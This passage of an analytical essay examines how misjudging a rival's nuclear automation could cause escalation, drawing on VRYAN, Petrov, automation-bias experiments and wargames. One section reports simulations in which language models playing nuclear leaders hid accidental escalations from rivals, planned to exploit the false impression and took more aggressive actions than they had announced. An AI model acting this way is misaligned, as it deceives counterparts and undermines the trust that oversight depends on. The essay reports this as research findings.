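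If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, the 12-point rise in the first survey would fall to about 2 points for someone who shared the sceptic's estimate of 0.18, and to about 7 points for someone who shared the worrier's 0.57. But the effect may not shrink this way, because uncertainty about the machine could itself make people more cautious if the first explanation of the MPs' answers is right. Respondents saw a far smaller difference between a machine and a human leader than the invented example's 90 and 5 per cent, so the example probably exaggerates how much a credible machine would add to a threat.

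The experiments give some evidence about how people judge the risk of a system once they know it exists. The second public sample and the MPs read the same wording, with the same confirmation from the intelligence agencies, yet they differed on whether automation made an accident more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have had more faith that a country would test such a system before using it. If so, the MPs were guessing, because the scenario gave no information about Russian testing. Two governments could disagree in the same way about a system they both believed existed. However, the survey asked only how likely an accident was, not how much risk respondents thought Putin believed he was taking.

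## How automated assessment can distort the picture of a rival

Software that a government might use to get a more objective view of its rival, free of the biases Jervis described, still depends on human judgment, because people choose its data and other people decide how much to trust its output. The Soviet Union had trouble with both in the early 1980s, and researchers have since measured how people respond to machine advice and how language models judge an opponent.

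### A score for the danger of attack

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer model called VRYAN to warn of an American nuclear first strike. The name came from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of the public information about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the American president. The report stayed secret until 2015.

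According to the board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet officials reportedly considered a score of 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerous, because they expected a large enough lead to tempt the United States to strike. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

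The score could fall even if nobody in Washington had ever considered an attack. If the American total grew by 3 per cent a year and the Soviet total by 1 per cent, a Soviet score of 60 would drop to about 49 in ten years. Slow Soviet growth would then look like a growing American threat. The computer's arithmetic could be perfect and the result could still be misleading, because its designers had assumed a link between American strength and an American attack.

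From 1981 the KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a strike, such as lights burning late in defence ministries or unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that he and his colleagues mostly did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the alarming signs anyway, because headquarters had asked for them and doubting headquarters was bad for their careers. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. Some of the reports reportedly went into the computer model.

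Bayes' rule shows how far such a loop can distort an estimate. Suppose headquarters starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the West is preparing to attack, and assumes each alarming report is twice as likely if the West is preparing to attack as if it is not. After five reports, the odds rise from 1/99 to 32/99, a probability of about 24 per cent. But if officers would have sent the same five reports in either case, the reports are not evidence of an attack, and the estimate should still be 1 per cent.

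A computer can make this mistake harder to spot. Someone reading a cable from London might know the officer who wrote it and wonder whether he was trying to please his superiors. A minister given a score of 45 can't do the same, because the score combines thousands of judgements like that officer's and doesn't show who made them.

### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual command exercise in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The advisory board concluded that the Soviet reaction was unusual and probably reflected real fear. It cited the heightened alert of Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland, and judged that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised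 against raising the American alert level in response. The board thought he had made the right choice, but by instinct, because nobody had told him how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

The board also criticised American intelligence analysts for being too sure of their 1984 conclusion that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and that much of the Soviet alarm was propaganda. Americans knew that their own government was not planning a first strike, which may have made it hard for them to believe that anyone in Moscow feared one.

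Some historians think the danger was much smaller. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) draws on archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet officials recognised Able Archer as an exercise and did not come close to war. Miles also found that the Soviet warning effort was still being built in 1983, so it could hardly have driven decisions as popular accounts suggest.

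The alerts do not settle the dispute. Under the threshold rule for acting on a doubtful warning, an air force commander should raise readiness at a 5 per cent probability of attack if being caught unprepared would be 19 times as bad as a needless alert. A commander who was 95 per cent sure that Able Archer was an exercise could therefore have ordered the same precautions as one who expected an attack. The board may be right that the alerts were real and unusual even if Miles is right that the leadership did not expect an attack.

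VRYAN is a good example of how a model can turn its designers' fears into an apparently neutral measurement. It is not known whether its score changed what any Soviet leader did in 1983, and if Miles is right, it probably changed very little.

### Petrov's screen

Six weeks before Able Archer, on the night of 26 September, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a siren sounded and a large red screen in front of Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer, flashed "launch" and "missile strike". The system's confidence rating for the alert was "highest".

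The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. Soviet warning satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night, the sun, the satellite and the clouds lined up so that the reflected light resembled missile exhaust.

The "highest" rating could only reflect how well the signal matched what the system was designed to detect. Petrov could also consider whether an American attack made sense, and he later said he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing.

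An example with invented numbers shows why these doubts mattered. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 per cent. If a crisis has raised the nightly chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is real is about 50 per cent, which was Petrov's own estimate.

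The small number of missiles is further evidence of a false alarm. If one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of ten and its probability drops from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

VRYAN was separate from the warning system that raised Petrov's alarm, but an error in VRYAN could also have made a false alarm more dangerous. When an alarm sounds, an officer's existing belief about how likely an attack is matters as much as the quality of the sensor. If the Soviet government had convinced itself, with a computer's help, that the Americans might soon strike, it would have had good reason to believe the next false alarm.

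Horowitz and colleagues treat Petrov as someone who resisted automation bias. He had some advantages that others might not have, including a reason to distrust the warning system and a report of only five missiles. His main argument was that a real attack would involve many more, so it would have supported the alarm if the clouds had produced 500 apparent launches.

### How readily people follow a machine

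Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or to act on an alert that is wrong. Horowitz and colleagues report that participants in flight simulators made both mistakes when they had a very good but imperfect automated aid. Some trusted the aid even when their training gave them reason to think the plane was in danger.

American soldiers trusted an automated system too much in Iraq in 2003, when crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The crews had the final say on whether to fire, but they believed the information from the radar system. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units.

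The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence supports it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. A rule that officers should always trust their own judgement would therefore have helped Petrov but not the crew of the *Vincennes*.

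*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The participants were about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

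After most answers, a supposed teammate made a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. They counted how often participants changed their answers.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For advice from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about the technology, how familiar it was to them and how much experience they had with it:

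| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | Highest switching rate | Switching at the highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background relied on the AI more than those with none or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong.

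The curve is real but fairly shallow. The experiment is also better evidence of who relies on a machine than of who relies on one too much, because a switch is not always a sign of bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as thoroughly tested. The advice was wrong about half the time, but participants had no way of knowing this.

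Kahn and colleagues later came closer to measuring excessive reliance. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the comparison group. They were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it had not, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

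The researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves, to separate good reliance on AI from bad. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets did so less often. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may protect officers from automation bias, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Another likely reason is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they needed advice less. The surveys of the public also dated from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

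Even a well-trained officer may find it harder to question a very reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A nuclear warning system is supposed to be right nearly every time, and its operators may spend whole careers without seeing it make a serious mistake. Petrov knew that his system was unfinished, which made it easier for him to question.

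Speed and small staffs may add to the problem. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets. Before 2026, a unit of 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly cut work that took hours or days to minutes. These examples involve conventional targeting, but a nuclear staff that shrank in the same way would have far fewer people who could notice an error.

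None of these experiments asked people to judge a rival's intentions. Whether an aircraft has a tapered wing is a matter of fact, and participants learned during practice whether their answers were right. An analyst who uses software to estimate whether Moscow would tolerate an automatic launch system may never learn whether the estimate was right. People would probably rely more on a machine when they can't check its answer, but the experiments did not test that.

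### Language models as judges of a rival

A language model produces an argument that can cover a rival's motives, bluffs and red lines, and this may be more persuasive than the number produced by the Soviet computer model VRYAN. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that several earlier models tended to escalate in simple conflict simulations.

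In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer simulations that also recorded how well each model judged its opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer versions have since replaced these models, as Payne expected.

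On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival in writing and predicted the rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options. Payne had placed these on a hidden scale: negative values for concessions, 0 for a return to the starting positions, 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

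| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Overall tendency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% | Hardly any |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% | Rivals 43 points more aggressive than forecast |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% | Rivals 55 points less aggressive than forecast |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its rivals and Gemini to overestimate them. Two governments relying on different products could therefore get opposite errors about the same opponent, even if neither had asked for an optimistic or pessimistic view.

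The average errors are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. At the bottom, 80 points separate a withdrawal from a full-scale invasion. Near the top, the single step from a wider nuclear campaign to a threat against major cities is 125 points. An error of 85 points could therefore be enormous or trivial, depending on where it falls on the scale. The share of forecasts that were at least 200 points too low is more informative, because an error that large usually means the forecast missed a move to the nuclear threshold or well beyond it.

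Some of the worst errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2's average action was 78 in games without one, but 200 when it had to be ahead by a fixed turn. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for most of 18 turns, Gemini forecast that it would make an all-out conventional effort on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes. Gemini's forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's record, but the approaching deadline had made that record a poor guide to its next move.

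Payne also found cases of projection, which is close to mirror imaging. Claude often took more aggressive action than it had announced. In its written assessment, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control or a failure to foresee how others would react, although Claude's own notes described it as deliberate. Such notes may not show what caused a model's choice, and Payne acknowledges that they could be explanations made up afterwards. But a human reader would see the assessment, which here attributed a rival's strategy to incompetence.

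### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne built accidents into the game to see how the models would interpret unplanned escalation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a nuclear signal, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that this was an accident. Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games and 46 of the 329 turns.

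No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so, and some planned to exploit the false impression. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2's assessment referred to the opponent's "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

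Whether it was an error to assume that a sudden jump was deliberate depended on the opponent. Claude exceeded its announced intentions in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions at the middle and upper levels of the scale. Accidents affected at most about 15 per cent of such actions, so at least three-quarters of these jumps must have been deliberate, and a rival that assumed intent would usually have been right. GPT-5.2 exceeded its announced intentions in only about 10 per cent of turns, so an accident was a much more plausible explanation for a sudden jump.

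The accident rule twice turned a very aggressive choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. The model had chosen a limited nuclear campaign in one game and a final warning in the other. Anyone who saw only the outcomes would have concluded that the model was willing to destroy the enemy's cities, and would have overestimated the risk it had accepted.

The rules of the game probably explain some of the aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. This makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight concessions, or that 20 of the 21 games involved at least a tactical nuclear strike. Some scenarios encouraged escalation even more strongly. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

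The briefings also described the leaders the models were playing. They called one erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and GPT-5.2 later used almost the same words in its assessment of Gemini, which was playing that leader. Much of this apparent insight into an opponent came from the instructions. An intelligence service that briefed a language model with its own assumptions about Moscow or Beijing could likewise mistake the model's answer for a second opinion. KGB headquarters made a similar mistake when it took reports from London that reflected its own fears as evidence for them.

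The study involved only 21 games and had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have forecast any better. The models also played national leaders, whereas in practice they are more likely to advise leaders. Payne himself says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The games do show that a fluent and detailed assessment of a rival can be badly wrong when it matters most.

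### The case for machine assessment

Human analysts also misread their rivals, so an imperfect machine could still improve on them. Zatsepina reviews several arguments for this view. Black and colleagues (2024) think well-designed AI could analyse complex situations faster and more accurately, making governments less likely to misinterpret an adversary's actions. Holmes and Wheeler (2024) suggest AI could generate a wider range of scenarios and help leaders understand a rival's motives and red lines.

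Some evidence supports this. Claude's forecasts in Payne's games had almost no overall bias, and two-thirds of them came within 50 points of what the opponent did. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better. Software could also help counter the biases Jervis described. An analyst could ask it for the three best innocent explanations of a missile test, or have it assess the same evidence with the country names removed, and career concerns would not affect its assessments.

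These benefits seem most achievable for detection. States have carried out thousands of missile tests and space launches, and satellites have recorded sunlight on clouds every day for decades. Engineers can use these records to train a system to distinguish launches from sunlight, and then check how often it is right. A modern system might well have avoided the false alarm that Petrov faced. An enemy could still try to deceive it. Horowitz and colleagues warn that false data can cause neural networks to make errors with high confidence, and that tampering with the training data can teach them the wrong thing.

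Judging whether a rival intends to attack is much harder, because nobody has launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. Developers can use the many days without an attack to estimate how often a system raises false alarms, but they have no real attacks to show how often it would miss one. They can simulate attacks, but good results on simulations mainly show that the system's judgments match the assumptions of the people who designed the simulations.

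The lack of attacks provides a little information. If the yearly chance of one had been constant and above about 3.7 per cent, the probability of eighty years without any would have been less than 5 per cent. But the record is almost as consistent with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 as with one in a million. As the calculation about Petrov's alarm showed, even a hundredfold difference can determine whether an alarm is almost certainly false or quite possibly real. More computing power can't improve the estimate, because there have been no attacks to learn from.

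Near-misses might help fill the gap, but governments keep many of them secret. Zatsepina argues that a model trained on incomplete records could give biased advice without anyone realising how much was missing. The cases that became public, like Petrov's, also ended well. A model trained on them might predict that alarms will always be false, or that somebody will always stop in time.

She adds that a system built on one country's idea of deterrence can produce a wrong assessment of a rival even when it works as designed. More accurate sensors would not correct this error.

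There is even less evidence on how much risk a rival has accepted by automating its own command system. Even the people who built and ran Perimeter disagree about how it worked. A language model asked about it would have to rely largely on the same interviews and newspaper articles as everyone else, many of which call it a doomsday machine.

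## How the misjudgment leads to accidental or inadvertent escalation

A wrong estimate of a rival's automation causes harm when a government acts on it. A government that underestimates the risk its rival has accepted may bomb a radar, hold a large exercise at a bad time or respond to a malfunction with force. One that overestimates the risk may raise its own alert level or build an automatic system to match the one it wrongly believes its rival has. The resulting escalation can be accidental for one side and inadvertent for the other.

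### Strikes on shared sensors and links

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen argued that a large conventional war in Europe could have pushed Moscow towards nuclear use even if NATO did not intend to threaten Soviet nuclear forces. NATO aircraft attacking Soviet air defences could have disabled radars that also warned of nuclear attack, and NATO submarines could have sunk Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. James Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) applied similar reasoning to the satellites, radars and communication links that now serve both conventional and nuclear forces. One danger he describes is "misinterpreted warning", in which a state mistakes an attack on such a system for preparation for a nuclear strike.

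The introduction to a 2026 roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker might expect its rival to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. That expectation may be reasonable when people make the decision, but it could be badly wrong if a machine does. Posen and Acton worried that leaders might misread an attack, but a system that reacts by itself when sensors or communication links fail could escalate the conflict without anyone misreading anything.

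The attacker's error in this case is to believe that a person would examine the damage before any response, and the escalation is inadvertent.

Military planners know about shared systems and try to avoid hitting the wrong ones. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), expect staff officers to check a plan for this danger, but warn that AI planning software with faulty code or incomplete data could give the danger too little weight. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that shared systems and complex networks both make inadvertent escalation more likely. An autonomous weapon could also hit a nuclear command link it was not directed to attack, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, which would make the strike itself accidental.

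An example with invented numbers shows how the attacker's estimate of automation matters. Suppose a strike on a radar has a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear response if the rival has automated its response, and a 1 per cent chance if it has not. A government that puts the probability of automation at b will see this risk:

perceived risk = b × 0.10 + (1 − b) × 0.01

The sceptic and the worrier who watched the same missile test put b, the probability that the rival has automated, at 0.18 and 0.57. They therefore estimate the risk from a strike at about 2.6 and 6.1 per cent respectively. If both their governments tolerate a risk of up to 3 per cent, only the sceptic's government strikes. If the rival has automated, that government runs a 10 per cent risk, more than three times its limit.

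With these figures, a government strikes whenever it thinks automation is less than about 22 per cent likely. However, knowing that the machine exists would not be enough to prevent a strike. Suppose the worrier still puts b at 0.57 but assumes that the rival has built in good safeguards, which reduce the risk with automation to only 4 per cent. The perceived risk falls to about 2.7 per cent, and the worrier's government strikes too. It has made the error that the 2019 claim describes, misjudging how much danger the rival was willing to accept rather than what the rival has built.

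A war would probably involve more than one such strike. If each carries an independent 10 per cent risk, ten carry a combined risk of about 65 per cent. Yet every strike that brings no response looks like evidence that there is no machine. By Bayes' rule, ten strikes without a response would lower the sceptical government's estimate of the probability that the machine exists from 18 per cent to about 8 per cent. Its perceived risk from the next strike would fall from 2.6 to 1.7 per cent, while the true risk stayed at 10 per cent.

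In this example, the misjudgment would not matter if automation raised the risk from 1 per cent to only 3 per cent. Both governments would strike whatever they believed about the machine, and neither would exceed its risk tolerance.

### Exercises and jamming

A launch system that works in routine conditions may fail in unusual ones. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line, according to Horowitz and colleagues. An automated command system might first encounter a rival's jamming, or a very large exercise near the country's borders, during a crisis.

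A government that jams signals or holds exercises at such a moment may overestimate its rival's margin of safety, assuming that the rival's system can absorb the disturbance because its own could. If the rival's system then fires by mistake, the launch is accidental for the rival, and the escalation is inadvertent for the government that caused the disturbance.

Suppose that in a crisis, a system like Perimeter has a 1 in 100 chance of falsely detecting a nuclear explosion and a 1 in 100 chance of losing its link to the leadership through a fault. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If an enemy jams the link throughout the crisis, the chance of a false detection while the link is down rises to 1 in 100. Any crew at the end of the sequence would still have to act, but they would have one less reason to doubt the system's report.

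A state that jams its rival's communications might see this as a precaution, because a leader who cannot reach the missile crews cannot order them to fire. Against a dead hand system, jamming could instead cause a launch. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials who learned of it through spies said that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

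Lindsay also explains that a state that has secretly found a way into its rival's command network cannot reveal this without prompting the rival to close the gap. The two therefore enter a crisis with different ideas of who is stronger, and each may expect the other to back down. Secret automation would make this worse, because the intruder might believe it had prevented retaliation when it had disabled only the part of the system that people controlled.

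There is no known case in which foreign jamming or an exercise set off an automatic nuclear response. During the Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet commanders, not machines, ordered the alerts. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* retells an incident from Scott Sagan's work that shows how a high alert can magnify a trivial event. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, an intruding bear at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

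### A malfunction that looks like an attack

A government that thinks its rival is too careful to fire by mistake may conclude that a stray missile was deliberate. If it fires back, believing that it is only retaliating, the rival, which never meant to fire, may see an unprovoked attack. The first launch is accidental escalation, and the reply is inadvertent escalation.

Suppose two observers agree that a rival would deliberately fire just one missile in one crisis out of 1,000, but disagree about how careful the rival is. The first thinks accidental launches happen in one crisis out of 100, and the second thinks they happen in one out of 10,000. If a single missile lands during a crisis, the first observer would put the chance that it was deliberate at about 9 per cent, and the second would put it at about 91 per cent.

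Drones could produce more incidents of this kind. In a scenario described by the Arms Control Association, one state's autonomous system malfunctions and damages another's nuclear launcher. If the second state were on high alert, it could mistake the damage for a limited escalation or the start of a pre-emptive attack. Even an unarmed reconnaissance drone near the launchers might cause alarm if the second state mistook it for a weapon.

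A real test came on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile crashed near Mian Channu and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the incursion the next day, said the missile was unarmed and demanded an explanation. On 11 March India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch. That August, after an inquiry, India dismissed three air force officers for deviating from standard procedures.

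Pakistan did not fire back. According to press reports, its forces had prepared to do so but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. Pakistani officials publicly questioned India's safeguards and asked for a joint investigation, so they seem to have believed that India could have an accident. If their doubts about Indian safety were sincere, those doubts may have helped to prevent escalation.

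Other clues pointed to an accident. There was only one missile, it hit nothing of military value, and the two countries were not in a crisis. A stray missile would have been much harder to recognise in May 2025, when India and Pakistan were firing missiles at each other. If deliberate single launches were 50 times as common as accidents, even an observer with a realistic view of India's safety record would put the chance of an accident at only 2 per cent.

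The BrahMos case shows that a nuclear-armed state can correctly interpret a rival's accident under favourable conditions. It is weaker evidence about automated command, because the missile was not part of an automatic response and people on the Pakistani side had time to think. An automatic system that relied on radar alone would have detected a fast missile crossing the border, but it would not have had India's explanation, which came two days later and turned out to be incomplete.

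### Higher alerts and copied machines

A government that overestimates its rival's automation may fear that a machine is about to act, or that the rival could now strike faster than it can respond. It may then raise its alert level or authorize more officers to launch weapons. Raising the alert level is deliberate, but it can cause inadvertent escalation if the rival mistakes it for preparation to attack. Keeping more weapons ready to fire also makes accidental escalation more likely.

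The rival has reason to be suspicious. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to launch on warning. Suppose the rival thinks an attack is 5 per cent likely, then sees an alert that is seven times as likely before an attack as at other times. Its estimate rises to about 27 per cent. The insecure state in the earlier example raised its alert level at 25 per cent, so it would also raise it here, which would appear to confirm the first government's fears.

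Governments do not always respond this way. In February 2022, President Putin put Russian nuclear forces on what he called a "special combat duty regime". The order caused alarm in the West, but the United States did not raise its own nuclear alert level. American officials could see whether Russian forces were moving, but they would have had much less to observe if they had feared a change in launch software.

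A government might also copy a system that its rival never built. Similarly, in the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles when it had only a handful, and fear of a "missile gap" helped to justify a large American build-up. Zatsepina thinks the fear of falling behind is now driving competition in military AI.

The British survey experiments provide a little evidence of how people react to a rival's automation. Schwartz and Horowitz found that members of the public who read an automated nuclear threat were more willing to raise military spending, and less willing to support nuclear disarmament, than those who read a vague threat. But support for a stronger military doesn't imply support for an automatic launch system, and a democracy with submarines at sea might prefer to buy more of them.

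If a state copied a machine it wrongly believed its rival had, the copying would take years to cause harm, and the escalation would be accidental. If both states built machines that each had a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in 20 years would be about 4 per cent, compared with zero if neither had built one. The original error would also be hard to find afterwards, because once the rival had seen the copy and built its own machine, the mistaken belief would have become true.

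### What players did in wargames

Wargames can show how people behave in crises that have not happened. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on one with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which had the same military and economic strength as its nuclear-armed rival, "Other State". About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

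In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized it. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for a time. They told other teams that the rival had such a weapon against them. For the remaining teams, either both sides had the weapon or neither did.

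| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Planned a cyberattack on the rival's NC3, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Just over 30%, with the group below | None |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, with the group above | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about 9 per cent of all teams did, and all of those teams had the cyber weapon. The groups were small, so 21 per cent of one group was only about half a dozen teams. Still, the pattern does not fit the idea that fear of losing control makes a government strike first. In the first scenario, 60 per cent of the players with only the weakness said it made their team more restrained about nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their own weapons would work.

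Overconfidence seems to have been more dangerous. The researchers had described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same words, with the same uncertainties, but players tended to trust the weapon more than they feared the weakness. Some teams without a cyber weapon assumed they had one and planned around it. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario discussed destroying or disabling the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on the rival's command system. Nineteen of those 39 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes.

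A less visible effect of the weakness was that many of the teams that had it turned to pre-delegation or automation. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the rival about this.

No team faced a live opponent, but combining two of these plans shows how a misjudgment could lead to war. A team that expected to paralyse its rival with a cyberattack might have faced one whose commanders had orders to treat such an attack as a reason to fire. In the second scenario, more than four-fifths of the teams with the cyberweapon chose to use it. Telling those teams about the orders might have deterred some of them, if they had believed it.

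Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be, so the percentages are not forecasts. The game supports the view that frightened governments may automate or delegate, and that confident ones may attack command systems. But it did not vary what players believed about the rival's automation, so it does not show that misjudging a rival would lead governments to do either.

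In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) describe a wargame they ran for RAND about a future crisis in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies, with AI and autonomous weapons in wide use. Players put their systems into fully autonomous mode to show resolve, and the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that the mix of humans and machines making decisions on each side affects how a conflict escalates, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

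This result fits the strike example in one respect. A player who switches to autonomous mode to look determined has accepted a risk, and an opponent who still expects a human to answer may misjudge that risk. But RAND's summary, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, describes the study as exploratory and limited to conventional crises. A single game can suggest how escalation might happen but not how often. Wong and colleagues recommended more games with other scenarios.

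*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a closer test, a randomised trial using games held in early 2023. The players, who had at least ten years' experience in national security, received different amounts of information about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The information covered the rival's whole national security system, so the games could not isolate the effect of beliefs about nuclear launch.

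### Reasons to doubt the danger

No known accident has led to nuclear escalation, as Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge, and this is the most obvious objection to the argument. The war in Ukraine is also somewhat reassuring. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, the kind of target that worried Posen and Acton, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to take the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. It could have seen the same damage from an American missile very differently.

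The absence of a case is also consistent with a real but small danger. Suppose that nuclear-armed states fight a serious war with each other once in 50 years, that half of these wars include a strike on a shared warning or command system, that one in five of the states attacked has automated its response, and that one in ten such strikes triggers it. There would be one nuclear response every 5,000 years on average, and the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 98 per cent. These figures are invented and don't prove that the danger exists either, but they illustrate how many things have to go wrong together. Most of the risk would fall within a few weeks of war, when a government would have the least time to correct its mistake.

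Another objection is that pre-emptive wars almost never happen, as Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found. Among the wars between states since 1816, Reiter counted only three in which one side attacked mainly because it expected the other to attack very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that leaders hold back partly because striking first is politically damaging.

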